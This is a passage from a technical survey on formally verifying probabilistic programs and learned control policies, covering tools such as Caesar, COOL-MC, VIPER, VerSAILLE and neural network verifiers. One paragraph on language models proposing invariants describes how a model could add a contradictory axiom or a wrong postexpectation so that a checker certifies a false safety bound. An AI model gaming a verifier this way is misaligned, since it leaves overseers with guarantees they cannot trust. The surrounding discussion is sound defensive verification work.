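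The search does not yet support nondeterministic choice, which Batz and colleagues leave for future work. It can therefore look for a certificate for a policy already written into the guards, but it can't select a policy. Part of the obstacle is the form of the constraints. If every policy has to be safe, each counterexample adds one linear constraint per branch, and linear programming still works. If only one policy has to be safe, at least one branch must pass, a condition that linear programming cannot handle directly. Solvers that can handle it were considerably slower in the experiments with more flexible templates.

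### Keeping the formulas small

The task that Caesar failed at k = 23 is an instance of a general problem. Consider a loop that goes through an array of N numbers and, for each positive one, flips a fair coin to decide whether to set x to 0. Writing out the expected final value of x for every combination of positive and non-positive entries takes 2^N lines. But this value depends only on the number of positive entries, m, and equals x/2^m, where x is the initial value.

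Basgöze and colleagues store such functions as decision diagrams, in which each node tests a condition and paths can share a continuation. For the array program, the diagram grows with N² instead of 2^N. An SMT solver also removes paths whose conditions contradict each other, which in one example reduced a diagram from 1,923,612 nodes to 1,723.

The verifier DDSolve raised the feasible size of a network protocol from 5 participants to 25, and that of several array programs from 5 entries to hundreds. Caesar remains the better choice for small programs, since it solved its own original benchmarks in less time than DDSolve takes to start. DDSolve also did badly on one array program that it could not prune, and on some tasks with nonlinear formulas, where pruning required too much computation. Users of the invariant rules currently have to rewrite a program with nested loops as a single loop.

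DDSolve handles both demonic and angelic choices, and adding such choices to the test programs made little difference to the comparison with Caesar. This is expected, because k-induction already takes the smaller of two functions at every step.

### Continuous random quantities

If a program draws a number from a continuous range, such as a robot's position error, the backward pass produces an integral, which SMT solvers handle poorly. In *Foundations for Deductive Verification of Continuous Probabilistic Programs*, Batz, Katoen and colleagues (2025) replace the integral with a Riemann sum. They divide the range into N equal intervals and, for an upper bound, use the integrand's largest value in each one.

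Their first example concerns the probability that a random point in the unit square lands inside a quarter circle of radius 1. The exact value is π/4, or about 0.785. Dividing each side of the square into N = 16 intervals gives 256 cells, of which 214 lie at least partly inside the circle. The upper sum is therefore 214/256, or about 0.836, and Caesar can verify the bound 0.85. A loop that draws M points then has at most 0.85 × M expected hits, for every M. Replacing the continuous range with 16 equally likely points would not guarantee an upper bound, because the result could be above or below the true value.

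Under mild conditions, the sums approach the exact value as N grows. The user still has to supply the loop invariant, and the sampling instruction studied draws from the uniform distribution. Other distributions matter for machine learning, and Schröer and colleagues name them as a challenge for using Caesar there.

### Which methods can help select a policy?

To select a policy, a tool has to accept a program with open choices and take the smaller value at each one.

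| Method | Where the invariant comes from | Open choices |
|---|---|---|
| Caesar with loop rules | the user | demonic, angelic or both in one program |
| Caesar with Storm | none needed, but the states must be finite | translated into an MDP |
| guess-and-counterexample search | the software | not yet supported |
| DDSolve | the user, or none if unrolling reaches a fixed point | demonic or angelic |
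| Riemann sums | the user | outside the programs the paper studies |

In principle, Riemann sums work with demonic choices. An upper sum is at least the integral for any function, including the minimum of two branch values, so an invariant that passes the check with the sum also passes with the integral.

Programs that mix both kinds of choice are useful when an agent faces an opponent or an environment with unknown behaviour. The calculation then uses the smaller expected harm at each of the agent's choices and the larger at each of the opponent's.

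A successful check shows that a safe policy exists, but the user still has to write the branch comparisons into the guards. Rerunning the verifier on the finished program is an easy safeguard, and it would have exposed the incorrect 6y printed in the original paper's nested-loop example.

### Language models as a source of invariants

The guess-and-counterexample search can only find invariants that fit its templates. It would never find 1 − 0.95^d for the robot, though a person who sees that the robot must survive d slow steps can easily write it down. A language model could supply such guesses, and a checker could then accept each one or return a counterexample, so a bad guess would waste time but could not make an unsafe policy pass.

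Claude Fable 5 proposed an invariant for the robot's Pareto front, and Verscht and colleagues verified it in Lean. This shows that a model can find an invariant with a fairly complicated shape, but one accepted proposal is not enough to estimate a success rate. Schröer and colleagues' plans for Caesar include finding invariants with both language models and classical search methods.

This division of labour is safe only if the model supplies just the invariant. Caesar accepts the axioms for user-defined functions without proof. Suppose a model supplies the power function along with its invariant and adds the axiom that pow(n) is always at least 1. This contradicts the other axioms, which make pow(1) equal to 0.95, and a solver can derive anything from a contradiction, including a failure probability of 0. The model should not supply the program or the postexpectation either, because if the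 postexpectation is wrong, the checker can verify a valid bound on a quantity other than the intended one.

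## How do exact checks of small learned policies turn out?

The one-step test needs an invariant supplied by a person or a program. If the policy can reach only finitely many states, software can compute its exact probability of harm without an invariant. This works even if the policy is a neural network that nobody can interpret, because the method requires only the action the network takes in each state.

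### From a network to a Markov chain

The software starts in the initial state, computes the policy's action there and adds every state to which that action can lead. It repeats this for each new state until no more appear. The result is the policy's Markov chain. If the robot that goes slowly until distance 2 and then hurries starts at distance 5, the chain has six states: the distances 5, 4, 3 and 2, failure and arrival. The software never evaluates the policy at distance 1, because the robot never stops there under this policy.

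A probabilistic model checker then solves one equation per state to find the probability of harm. For this robot, the solution gives the same numbers that we had to supply as the policy's invariant in the one-step test.

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) automated this procedure for trained networks. The user describes the MDP in PRISM, a modelling language built from guarded commands. COOL-MC queries the network, builds the chain and passes it to Storm, the model checker that Caesar also uses for finite programs. Storm computes the probability of harm for the whole chain, up to a small numerical error, whereas simulation would only estimate it from a sample of runs. COOL-MC uses only the network's outputs, so the architecture doesn't matter.

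The number of reachable states and transitions matters. In one of the paper's tasks, an agent on a grid has to avoid two moving obstacles. The authors used a laptop with 8 GB of memory.

| Task | States in the MDP | States under the policy | Transitions in the MDP | Transitions under the policy | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| taxi | 8,576 | 252 | 39,608 | 507 | succeeded |
| 10 × 10 grid | 1.08 million | 1.00 million | 119 million | 29 million | succeeded |
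| 11 × 11 grid | 1.89 million | 1.77 million | 212 million | 52 million | succeeded |
| 12 × 12 grid | 3.15 million | 2.99 million | 360 million | 89 million | failed |

On the 10 × 10 grid, Storm ran out of memory on the full MDP but built the chain in 52 minutes and checked it in 4. Fixing the policy removed three quarters of the transitions but few of the states, because the agent and the obstacles can still end up in almost any combination of cells. Three objects on 100 cells give 100³ states, and another obstacle would multiply that number by 100. The taxi's policy, in contrast, reaches only a small part of its MDP.

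COOL-MC can also check a policy whose inputs are imprecise. Suppose a taxi's fuel gauge cannot distinguish levels 8, 9 and 10. At each of these levels, COOL-MC then allows any action that the network would take at one of the three. This leaves some choices open, so the result is again an MDP. Storm computes the lowest and highest probability of running out of fuel. The highest probability is an angelic bound, but it covers only the few policies that the faulty gauge could produce.

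The other requirement is an exact model. In *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, Gross (2026) checked a treatment policy in an MDP that other researchers had built from about 17,000 patient records. The policy achieved the highest survival probability possible in this MDP. Further analysis showed that it relied mostly on the doses already given and much less on how the patient's condition was changing. Gross suspects that it learned a habit that may not carry over to other patients. The computed survival probability is correct for the MDP, but its accuracy in a hospital depends on how well the MDP describes real patients.

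### Networks written by language models

The most striking results so far come from networks that nobody trained. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, had language models write the weights of small policy networks as plain numbers. This is possible because such networks can express rules exactly. A common type of neuron outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, an operation called relu. For whole-number distances d,

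```
relu(d − 2) − relu(d − 3)  =  1 if d ≥ 3, and 0 otherwise
```

so two neurons are enough to tell the robot when to stop going slowly. Further neurons can combine several such tests into one rule.

The language model receives the PRISM model, the requirement and a short description of the task. It writes all the weights and lists 5 to 20 states with the intended action for each, so that software can detect when the network doesn't match those intentions. Two rounds of repair may follow. In the first, the language model receives the states where its network picks a suboptimal action, then edits the weights. In the second, COOL-MC and Storm compute the probability that the network meets the requirement. If it is too low, the language model receives this probability and some of the network's decisions, then tries again.

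Gross tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro on three tasks, with three runs each. In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross slippery ice without falling into a hole. In Transporter, a taxi must complete two jobs and refuel on the way. In Stock Market, a trader tries to turn a capital of 5 into 50. The accuracy in the table is the share of states in which the first version of the network picks an optimal action, averaged over the three runs.

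| Task | States | Best possible success probability | Accuracy, DeepSeek | Accuracy, Kimi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | 17 | 0.822 | 100% | 97.9% |
| Transporter | 8,560 | 1 | 59.5% | 98.8% |
| Stock Market | 14,551 | 1 | 100% | 100% |

All 18 networks reached the best possible probability before any repair. Two of DeepSeek's taxi networks did so even though they picked an optimal action in only 39% of the states, because their mistakes did not change the result from the initial state.

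The language models were far from reliable at writing networks. Of DeepSeek's 67 answers, 32 had the wrong shape, usually because a weight matrix had a row or two too many or too few. These errors wasted time but could not lead to a false guarantee, because Storm checked every network that the procedure returned. The networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The language models may also have seen Frozen Lake, a well-known benchmark, during training.

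### High accuracy is not a safety bound

Gross also set a harder requirement, that the taxi must complete both jobs and, until then, never have less than 4 units of fuel while carrying a passenger. Four of the six earlier taxi networks met this requirement with probability 1. The other two met it with probability 0, although they were equally good at completing jobs. When the language models were given the requirement, all six new runs produced a network that met it.

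In one of these runs, DeepSeek's first network met the requirement with probability 1 and had an accuracy of 37.9%. The first kind of repair raised its accuracy to 98.4%, but the probability fell to 0. After DeepSeek received Storm's result, one more edit brought the probability back to 1. In another run, the same kind of repair turned a failing network into one that met the requirement, so a network with higher accuracy can either meet the requirement or fail it.

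In the robot example with distances from 1 to 1,000, going slowly is always safest. A policy that takes fast steps only at distances 5, 3 and 1 agrees with the safest policy in 99.7% of the states, but starting from distance 5 it fails with probability 0.657, the highest for any policy. A policy that goes slowly at distances 1 to 5 and takes fast steps everywhere else agrees in only 0.5% of the states, yet from distance 5 it is as safe as possible. Accuracy gives every state the same weight, while the probability of harm depends on which states a run visits and how much a mistake in each one raises that probability.

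The exact result also applies only to the property that Storm checked. Gross checked the six networks written for two jobs, unchanged, on a task with three. Four completed all three jobs with probability 1, and two with probability 0. The earlier check could not have revealed this difference because it covered the networks' behavior only up to the end of the second job.

### Replacing the network with a decision tree

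If there are too many states to list, one option is to replace the network with a policy that is easier to analyse, such as a decision tree. The tree applies a series of tests to the state, such as whether d ≤ 2, and each sequence of results leads to an action. *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* (Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama, 2018) introduced VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate a network.

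VIPER records the network's actions in the states the network visits and trains a tree on these examples. It then runs the tree, labels the states the tree reaches with the actions the network would have taken there, adds them to the examples and trains a new tree. States where a bad action would lose more reward appear more often in the training data. Bastani and colleagues justify this weighting with an MDP in which the policy that agrees with the network most often is the wrong choice. In runs of length T, one policy disagrees with the network in a share of steps that shrinks towards 0 as T grows but earns no reward, while another disagrees in a constant share of steps and earns almost the maximum.

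They verified a different property in each of three tasks:

- In a simplified version of the video game Pong, they proved that the tree never misses the ball. A solver checked that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps, which covers games of any length. The first attempt turned up a counterexample, and the proof went through after they made the paddle slightly longer.
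- For the Atari version of Pong, they had no model of the game and could not prove that the tree wins. They instead verified its robustness, meaning that small changes to the input don't change the action.
- In cart-pole, where a cart has to balance a pole, they computed a region of starting states from which the system settles into its goal state. This used an approximation of the physics.

They also checked that the pole stays up for the first ten steps, which is a short time for this task. In *VESPA*, König, Marton and colleagues (2026) repeated the check over 200 steps with three new VIPER trees and three trees trained by another method. All six had almost perfect scores and passed the ten-step check, but the researchers could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. They found actual failing runs for two of the VIPER trees. One of these trees failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled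 starting states, so a test with 1,000 runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of exposing it. Such a tree would probably meet a limit on the probability of failure, but it is unsafe by König and colleagues' standard, which requires that no starting state lead to failure.

The method uses failed proofs to improve the tree. It traces each possible failure back to earlier states and starts half of the new training runs there. In a task where a car has to build up momentum to climb a hill, this produced a tree with a proof for every starting position in 53 of 60 runs, compared with 46 when the same procedure used ordinary starting states. In cart-pole, the average number of steps with a proof rose from 63.8 to at least 92.7, but no tree reached 200 steps, mostly because the verifier ran out of memory. The trees' average score on the cart-pole task also fell from 496 to 423 out of 500.

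### Turning a tree into guards

A tree is easy to translate into a program like those in the earlier sections. *Formal Methods with a Touch of Magic* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Avni and colleagues, 2020) describes each path from the top of the tree to an action as a list of tests joined by "and". If several paths end in the same action, we join them by "or". Adding each action's condition to its guard gives a program that follows the tree. The tree for the robot that hurries at the end has one test, "d ≤ 2", which gives the two guards we wrote earlier for this policy.

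Every state follows exactly one path through the tree, so only one action remains available and the program is a determinization. Storm can check it if there are finitely many reachable states. If there are infinitely many, Caesar can check the corresponding pGCL program, but somebody has to find an invariant.

Turning guards into a small tree is harder. Most trees compare one variable with a constant, so a guard like x² ≤ x + 1 must first be rewritten as a threshold on x, and a guard that compares two variables may have no exact tree of finite size. When several actions are optimal, the choice among them can make the tree smaller. In the gamble with success probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7, either coin is optimal when the player is missing an odd number of tokens, three or more. A policy that always flips the one-token coin at odd numbers needs 19 tests to cover up to 20 missing tokens. A policy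 that flips the one-token coin only when one token is missing, and otherwise the two-token coin, is also optimal and needs only one test.

### Searching for a small tree directly

A method that imitates one fixed policy cannot use this freedom. *SPOT* (Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a method may also use up a small tree's few tests on copying decisions that hardly matter. Recent methods therefore look for a good tree directly in the MDP. SPOT does this by alternating between evaluating the current tree and computing a better one.

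*Small Decision Trees for MDPs with Deductive Synthesis* (Andriushchenko, Češka and colleagues, 2025) uses a slippery maze to show that a smaller decision tree can be almost as fast as the best policy. The fastest policy reaches the exit in 12.8 steps on average and needs a tree with four levels of tests. The best tree with two levels takes 13.3 steps.

The tool dtPAYNT starts with the family of all trees up to a given depth. It computes the best policy that uses only actions available to some tree in the family. If this policy is no better than the best tree found so far, the tool discards the family. Otherwise, an SMT solver checks whether a tree in the family can represent the policy. If one can, that tree becomes the new best. If not, the tool splits the family in two and repeats the process for each part.

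In a model with 1.5 million states, dtPAYNT reduced an existing tree from 236 tests to 22 and lost less than 1% of the performance. It usually reached its 20-minute limit before finishing the search, so better trees may exist. The value it reports for a tree is still the tree's actual value in the MDP, which is enough for a safety bound. Some tasks have no good small tree. In one maze, the best tree with up to eight levels achieved only 76% of the possible improvement over acting at random.

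*Symbiotic Local Search for Small Decision Tree Policies in MDPs* (Andriushchenko, Ceska and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that improves a learned tree piece by piece, which works for MDPs too large for an exhaustive search. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović and Schilling, 2025) presents a method that finds the best tree by running the environment, without a formal model. The environment must be deterministic, and the user must supply a set of initial states and a limited choice of tests.

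### Does the guarantee carry over to the network?

If the tree replaces the network, the guarantee applies to the policy that runs. Often, though, the network stays in use and people use the tree just to analyse it, in which case the guarantee covers only the tree.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues studied a neural network that controls a taxi in an environment with almost 100 million possible states. They searched for runs with unusual behaviour, such as picking up a passenger who isn't the closest. When they gave the solver Z3 the network, it failed to find even a two-step run within 20 minutes. When they gave it a group of five decision trees that imitated the network, it found runs of six to nine steps in less than half a second each. Between 77% and 90% of these runs also occurred under the network. Replaying a run with the network shows whether it does, so trees are a good way to find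 faults. If the search finds none, the network may still have faults in states where its actions differ from those of the trees.

Farooq and Iqbal (2026), in *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, tried to measure this gap for a team of five drones. Their decision trees chose the same action as the networks 97.9% of the time. The model checker PRISM computed a collision probability of 0.3% for the trees. In 10,000 simulated runs of the networks, the collision rate was 0.2%.

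They also give a worst-case bound. A tree and a network behave identically until they first disagree, so the network can cause additional harm only in runs with at least one disagreement. The probability of such a run is at most the number of steps times the disagreement rate:

```
harm under the network  ≤  harm under the tree + steps × disagreement rate
                        =  0.003 + 200 × 0.021  =  4.203
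```

A probability bound above 1 is useless, as Farooq and Iqbal acknowledge. Proving their 1% limit this way would require the tree to agree with the network in at least 99.9965% of decisions. The evidence that the networks are safe therefore comes from the simulations, which would be just as informative without the trees. Even the 0.3% for the trees is not a strict bound, because the model relies on estimates of neighbouring drones' behaviour from sample runs.

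Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest a tree that gives a set of actions for each state instead of a single one. If the network's action is always in the set, an angelic bound over all the permitted actions also holds for the network. They left the construction of such trees for future work. The difficult part is proving that the network's action is always in the set. If we can list all reachable states, we can run the network on each one and don't need the tree. Otherwise, we have to reason about the network's weights in the proof.

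## What goes wrong when the policy is a neural network?

A neural network computes its output with a fixed formula, so the backward calculation needs no new rule to handle it. The assignment rule replaces a variable with an expression, and that expression can be an entire network. If a policy has too many reachable states to list, this substitution is the direct way to bring its weights into the proof. However, the resulting formulas are hard to work with, and they describe an idealized network that can differ from the one that runs.

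### Substituting the network

One neuron is enough for the robot that goes slowly until distance 2 and then hurries. The network computes y = max(0, 2.5 − d), and the robot takes a fast step if y is above 0.25:

```
y := max(0, 2.5 − d);
if  y > 0.25 → { fast step }
 □  y ≤ 0.25 → { slow step }
```

The backward pass reaches the assignment last and replaces y with its formula, so the guard of the fast step becomes max(0, 2.5 − d) > 0.25. If d is at most 2.5, the neuron outputs 2.5 − d, which exceeds 0.25 when d is below 2.25. If d is above 2.5, the neuron outputs 0 and the guard is false. The guard therefore simplifies to d < 2.25. For whole-number distances, this is the same as d ≤ 2, the guard we wrote by hand for this policy.

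The preimage of an action is the set of inputs for which the network picks that action. An action's guard describes its preimage, so translating a network into a guarded program means computing one preimage per action.

Every neuron of this type has two cases, so n neurons have up to 2^n combinations, many of which never occur. If d is the only input and the neurons form a single layer, each neuron switches at one distance, so n neurons divide the line into at most n + 1 intervals, with one combination in each. With more inputs and more layers, the number of combinations that occur can grow exponentially. For a controller with 270 neurons, the upper limit of 2^270 is about 2 × 10^81.

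We can avoid writing out all the cases by giving each neuron's output a name and passing the solver one short equation per neuron. The formula then grows only in proportion to the network's size, but the solver still has to search through the cases. A general-purpose solver such as Z3 gets stuck early, as it did on the neural taxi controller.

### Hardness in the worst case

*A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) traces the difficulty to a 2017 result by Guy Katz and colleagues, who showed that it is NP-hard to decide whether any input in a given region leads a network to a given kind of output. A fast algorithm for all networks would therefore also give fast algorithms for a large class of famously hard problems.

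One of those problems is 3-SAT, which asks whether yes-or-no variables can be set so that every clause in a list is true. A typical clause is "A or B or not C". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single neuron can test it:

```
relu(C − A − B)  =  1 if the clause is false, and 0 if it is true
```

A network's inputs can also lie between 0 and 1, but two more neurons per variable can detect this, because relu(A) − relu(2A − 1) is 0 when A is 0 or 1 and positive in between. Some input makes all of these expressions 0 exactly when the clauses can all be true together, so a tool that can decide whether such an input exists can also solve 3-SAT.

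In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on a benchmark of 100 networks built from random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables. Four of the 13 tools solved all 100. NP-hardness does little to rule out verifying particular networks, and the practical question is which ones today's tools can handle.

### What network verifiers can solve

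Most verifiers start by bounding the output over a region of inputs. The simplest method computes an interval for each neuron in turn. For example, relu(d − 2) − relu(d − 3) equals 1 for every d from 3 to 5. The first term lies between 1 and 3 and the second between 0 and 2, so interval arithmetic gives a range from −1 to 3 for the difference, because it ignores that both terms depend on the same d. Linear bounds preserve this dependence. They represent the terms as d − 2 and d − 3 in this region, which gives a difference of exactly 1.

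If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the region, or fixes one neuron's case, and tries again on each part. The tool alpha-beta-CROWN combines linear bounds with this splitting and runs on graphics processors. Marabou, which descends from the 2017 solver by Katz and colleagues, works more like an SMT solver. Alpha-beta-CROWN won the 2026 competition, which Marabou did not enter, by solving 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. It proved 1,982 properties and found counterexamples to 1,182.

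| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Solved by alpha-beta-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|
| stability of a drone controller | 275 | 6 | 80 of 80 |
| safety certificates for control tasks | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 of 12 |
| aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | 5 | 186 of 186 |
| small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | 123 of 200 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 3,072 | 160 of 200 |
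| VGG16 image classifier | 138 million | 150,000 | 18 of 18 |

The original checks on the collision-avoidance networks took between seconds and days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools solved all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per check.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to difficulty. The VGG16 questions concern small changes to one image, in some cases to a single pixel, so most neurons probably stay in the same case across all of those changes. The transformers are much smaller, but their attention layers use softmax, which involves exponentials, so the networks are not made up of linear pieces. A safety proof for a policy usually has to cover all relevant states instead of the neighbourhood of one image, so the three control benchmarks at the top of the table are the better comparison.

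### Computing the guards

A verifier checks one property of a region, while a guard requires a description of the whole preimage. Computing the exact size of a preimage is #P-hard, the counting version of NP-hard. Marzari and colleagues report that an exact method took 6,352 seconds for a network from a vertical collision-avoidance system. PREMAP, which approximates the preimage, took 12.8 seconds and covered 90.8% of it without including any inputs outside it. For a policy that lands a simulated spacecraft, PREMAP covered 75.1% of the preimage in 85 seconds.

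Approximate guards can still give a valid safety bound if each action's guard is true wherever the network might take that action. INVPROP computes outer bounds of this kind. With an inner approximation like PREMAP's, we can allow every action in the states that the tool has not assigned to any action. Where the guards allow more than one action, we take the largest expected harm, which is the angelic value. This solves the problem that remained with decision trees, of proving that the network's action is always among the permitted ones.

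However, the resulting bound is looser. Suppose a tool can show only that the one-neuron robot never takes a fast step from distance 3.5 or more and never takes a slow step from distance 2 or less. The tool then can't rule out either action at distance 3.

| Distance | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| exact guards | 0.3 | 0.335 | 0.368 | 0.400 |
| approximate guards | 0.3 | 0.51 | 0.535 | 0.558 |

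A single undecided state raises the bound at distance 5 from just under 0.4 to 0.558, so this calculation no longer proves that the policy meets the cap of 0.4.

### Single-step and multi-step checks

Marzari and colleagues divide verification methods into those that check a single decision and those that check entire runs. The first kind checks whether the network picks a forbidden action for any input in a given set. In their example, an obstacle is straight ahead and the network must not choose "forward", even if the sensor readings are slightly off. This check needs no model of the environment, and the verifiers in the competition can perform it directly.

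Determining whether the policy and its environment together can ever reach an unsafe state requires a multi-step check, which is much harder. One approach computes a set that contains all states reachable after one step, then after two, and so on, but the errors in these sets accumulate. Only three of the methods in the survey's overview are multi-step, and the field has no standard benchmarks for multi-step checks.

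The failure probability of our robot is a multi-step property, so we can't infer anything about it from just the single-step fact that the network never goes fast from distance 3 or more. We can connect the two with an invariant.

### Proving the envelope first and the network second

Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024), in *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, use an invariant in this way. Their method, VerSAILLE, begins with an abstract controller, called a control envelope, that leaves many choices open. Their running example is a car that follows another car:

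```
repeat any number of times {
    choose one:   brake fully                        (always allowed)
                  keep the relative speed            (if condition 1 holds)
                  any acceleration within limits     (if condition 2 holds);
    let the cars move for at most T seconds
}
```

The claim is that the gap between the cars stays positive, however many times the loop repeats. Differential dynamic logic is designed for programs that mix such choices with differential equations, and its theorem prover, KeYmaera X, checks the proof. As with loops in pGCL, the proof needs an invariant, but here the invariant is a true-or-false condition instead of a number.

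This part of the proof does not involve a network. Another tool, ModelPlex, then turns the envelope into a formula that relates the current state to the actions allowed in it. The last step is a question for a network verifier:

```
Is there an input that satisfies the invariant
and for which the network's action violates the formula?
```

Teuber and colleagues prove that if the network takes only branches that the envelope leaves open, the system stays safe for unlimited time with the network in place of the envelope. In Batz and colleagues' terms, such a network implements the envelope. Verifying this condition does not require reasoning about several steps or about differential equations.

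The questions usually contain products of variables, which standard network verifiers do not accept. A second method, Mosaic, splits each question into parts and replaces the curved boundaries with linear approximations. If a verifier finds a possible counterexample, Mosaic isolates the surrounding region in which every neuron stays in the same case. The network is linear there, so Z3 can check the original question with only the network's inputs as unknowns. In the collision-avoidance study, naive splitting could have produced 39 trillion questions, while Mosaic produced about 19,000.

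That study covered networks with 270 neurons that advise pilots to climb or descend. There is one network for each previous advisory, and Teuber and colleagues checked eight of them for encounters with aircraft in level flight. They proved the networks for "do not climb" and "do not descend" safe, in about 20 minutes each. The other six were unsafe, and finding all their counterexample regions took 3.7 to 5.5 hours per network, with 5,259 to 49,428 regions in each. In one case the previous advisory was to climb, and the network instead advised a descent that led to a near collision 6 seconds later. When the other aircraft was climbing or descending, a partial search found counterexamples even for the two networks that were safe in level flight.

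Networks for the car-following task took 47 to 300 seconds. In a third study, a controller had to steer an airship through random wind. It performed very well on average but was provably unsafe in large parts of the input space, because unlikely gusts could make it fail. VerSAILLE's guarantee is not probabilistic, so such a controller fails verification however rare the gusts are. It might have met a requirement that only capped the probability of failure.

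The same division of labour can also prove a probabilistic bound, although the paper does not do this. For the robot, we use the learned policy's failure probabilities as I, with 0.3 at distance 1. A fast step then passes the one-step test only at distances 1 and 2, and a slow step passes everywhere except at distance 2. This leaves two questions for the verifier:

```
Is max(0, 2.5 − d) > 0.25 for some d in {3, 4, 5}?     no
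Is max(0, 2.5 − d) ≤ 0.25 for d = 2?                   no
```

The network therefore takes only passing actions, and its failure probability from distance 5 is at most 0.39984. I contains all the probabilities, so the verifier only has to check yes-or-no properties of the network.

### Real numbers and floating-point numbers

Most of these proofs treat the network as a function on real numbers, but computers round the result of almost every operation. In double precision, the sum of 0.1 and 0.2 comes out slightly above 0.3, so a guard that tests whether the sum exceeds 0.3 is false in exact arithmetic but true on the computer. In single precision, the sum rounds to the same number as 0.3, and the guard is false. The program can therefore choose a different action from the one in the proof, and the action can also differ between computers.

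Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that floating-point error can invalidate real guarantees. They took image classifiers that a verifier had declared robust around certain images and ran them with five common implementations of the same network operations. In 82 of 320 test cases, they found a misclassified image that the verifier had ruled out, and every implementation had such failures.

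Jia and Rinard warn that a small safety margin guarantees nothing unless somebody proves that it exceeds the rounding error. A verifier can track that error with upper and lower bounds, but the proof then holds only for one way of carrying out the computation. Alternatively, the network can use coarsely rounded numbers throughout, so that small errors disappear. The one-neuron robot avoids the problem without these measures, because at whole-number distances its neuron outputs 1.5, 0.5 or 0, which computers represent exactly and which are far from 0.25.

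The 2026 competition dealt with part of the problem. Earlier rules allowed a counterexample to violate the input limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another refuted it, and both could count as correct. Counterexamples must now satisfy the original limits exactly, and the organizers run each one on a fixed version of the same software. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this reference run also rounds its results. PyRAT's developers describe their tool, which came third, as sound for floating-point arithmetic when it runs on an ordinary processor.

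Verifiers also contain ordinary bugs. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. Alpha-beta-CROWN gave one such answer and NeuralSAT gave 94. Vibecheck, which its developers wrote with Claude Code in two months, gave none and came second with 3,108 solved questions. The organizers can detect a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample. ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, 77 more than alpha-beta-CROWN, and nobody found a counterexample to any of them. The results therefore don't show whether ACT is much better at these questions or wrong about some of them. Ladner and colleagues' long-term goal is for verifiers to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

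Rounding errors near a guard's boundary matter less for a bound on expected harm than for a worst-case claim. In a narrow band around the boundary, we can allow either action and use the larger harm. The bound is valid if the band is provably wider than the rounding error, and it hardly changes if runs rarely enter the band.

### Uncountably many inputs

Batz and colleagues assume countably many states. A robot whose distances are whole numbers satisfies this assumption, but a network usually receives real-valued measurements. If the robot's step length varies continuously, the robot can reach uncountably many distances.

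With continuous variation, expected harm can't be defined as a sum over finite paths, because each path can have probability 0. The sum would then be 0, and every policy would look harmless. The correct definition uses an integral, and the theorems need new proofs for it. VerSAILLE avoids the problem because its logic has real-valued variables but no probabilities.

A program that stores everything as single-precision numbers meets the finite-state assumption, because each number has only about 4.3 billion possible values. The theorem then applies to a model in which the physical world is also rounded, so somebody has to show that the real system's harm is no higher than the model's.

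Riemann sums can also handle continuous random draws, with a network verifier bounding the integrand on each interval. But the number of intervals grows exponentially with the number of random quantities. Supermartingale certificates work with continuous states directly.

### Recurrent memory

A recurrent network carries a list of numbers, its hidden state h, from one step to the next. Its action depends on h as well as on the current input, so the policy is not memoryless in the original MDP. As with risk budgets and beliefs, we can fix this by adding h to the program's variables. Each step then begins with an assignment that computes the new h from the old h and the current input, and the policy is memoryless in the enlarged model.

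An invariant now has to cover every hidden state that can occur. The simplest approach bounds each number in h separately, but many combinations within those bounds never arise in any run. The proof can then fail because of a hidden state that the agent could never reach.

Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, ask what share of a recurrent network's possible hidden states leads to a bad action in a given position, such as moving towards a collision. Computing this share exactly is #P-hard. Their method, RNN-ProVe, trains a classifier on hidden states recorded during training, uses it to discard random hidden states that look impossible, and counts how many of the rest lead to bad actions.

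| Grid | Numbers in the hidden state | Share without filtering | Share with RNN-ProVe | Share with exact volume computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 23.9% | 1.4% | 1.4%, in about 220 seconds |
| 8 × 8 | 8 | 21.2% | 13.4% | 13.0%, in about 1,050 seconds |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | 4.9% | 0.8% | no result after 45 minutes |

RNN-ProVe took less than 0.03 seconds in each case. On the smallest grid, the unfiltered figure is about 17 times too high because it includes impossible memories.

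The result is a statistical estimate for discrete environments. On the largest grid, the stated error is 2.6 percentage points at 99% confidence, so the estimate of 0.8% is compatible with values from 0 to 3.4%. The error bound assumes that the classifier is as accurate on random hidden states as on the recorded examples used to test it. Like accuracy, the share does not account for how often each state occurs, so a policy with a share of 13% could be almost perfectly safe or fail in most runs.

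### Sampled actions

In many trained policies, the network gives each action a score, softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and the agent samples an action from them, so the same state can lead to different actions. In pGCL this is a probabilistic choice whose probabilities depend on the state.

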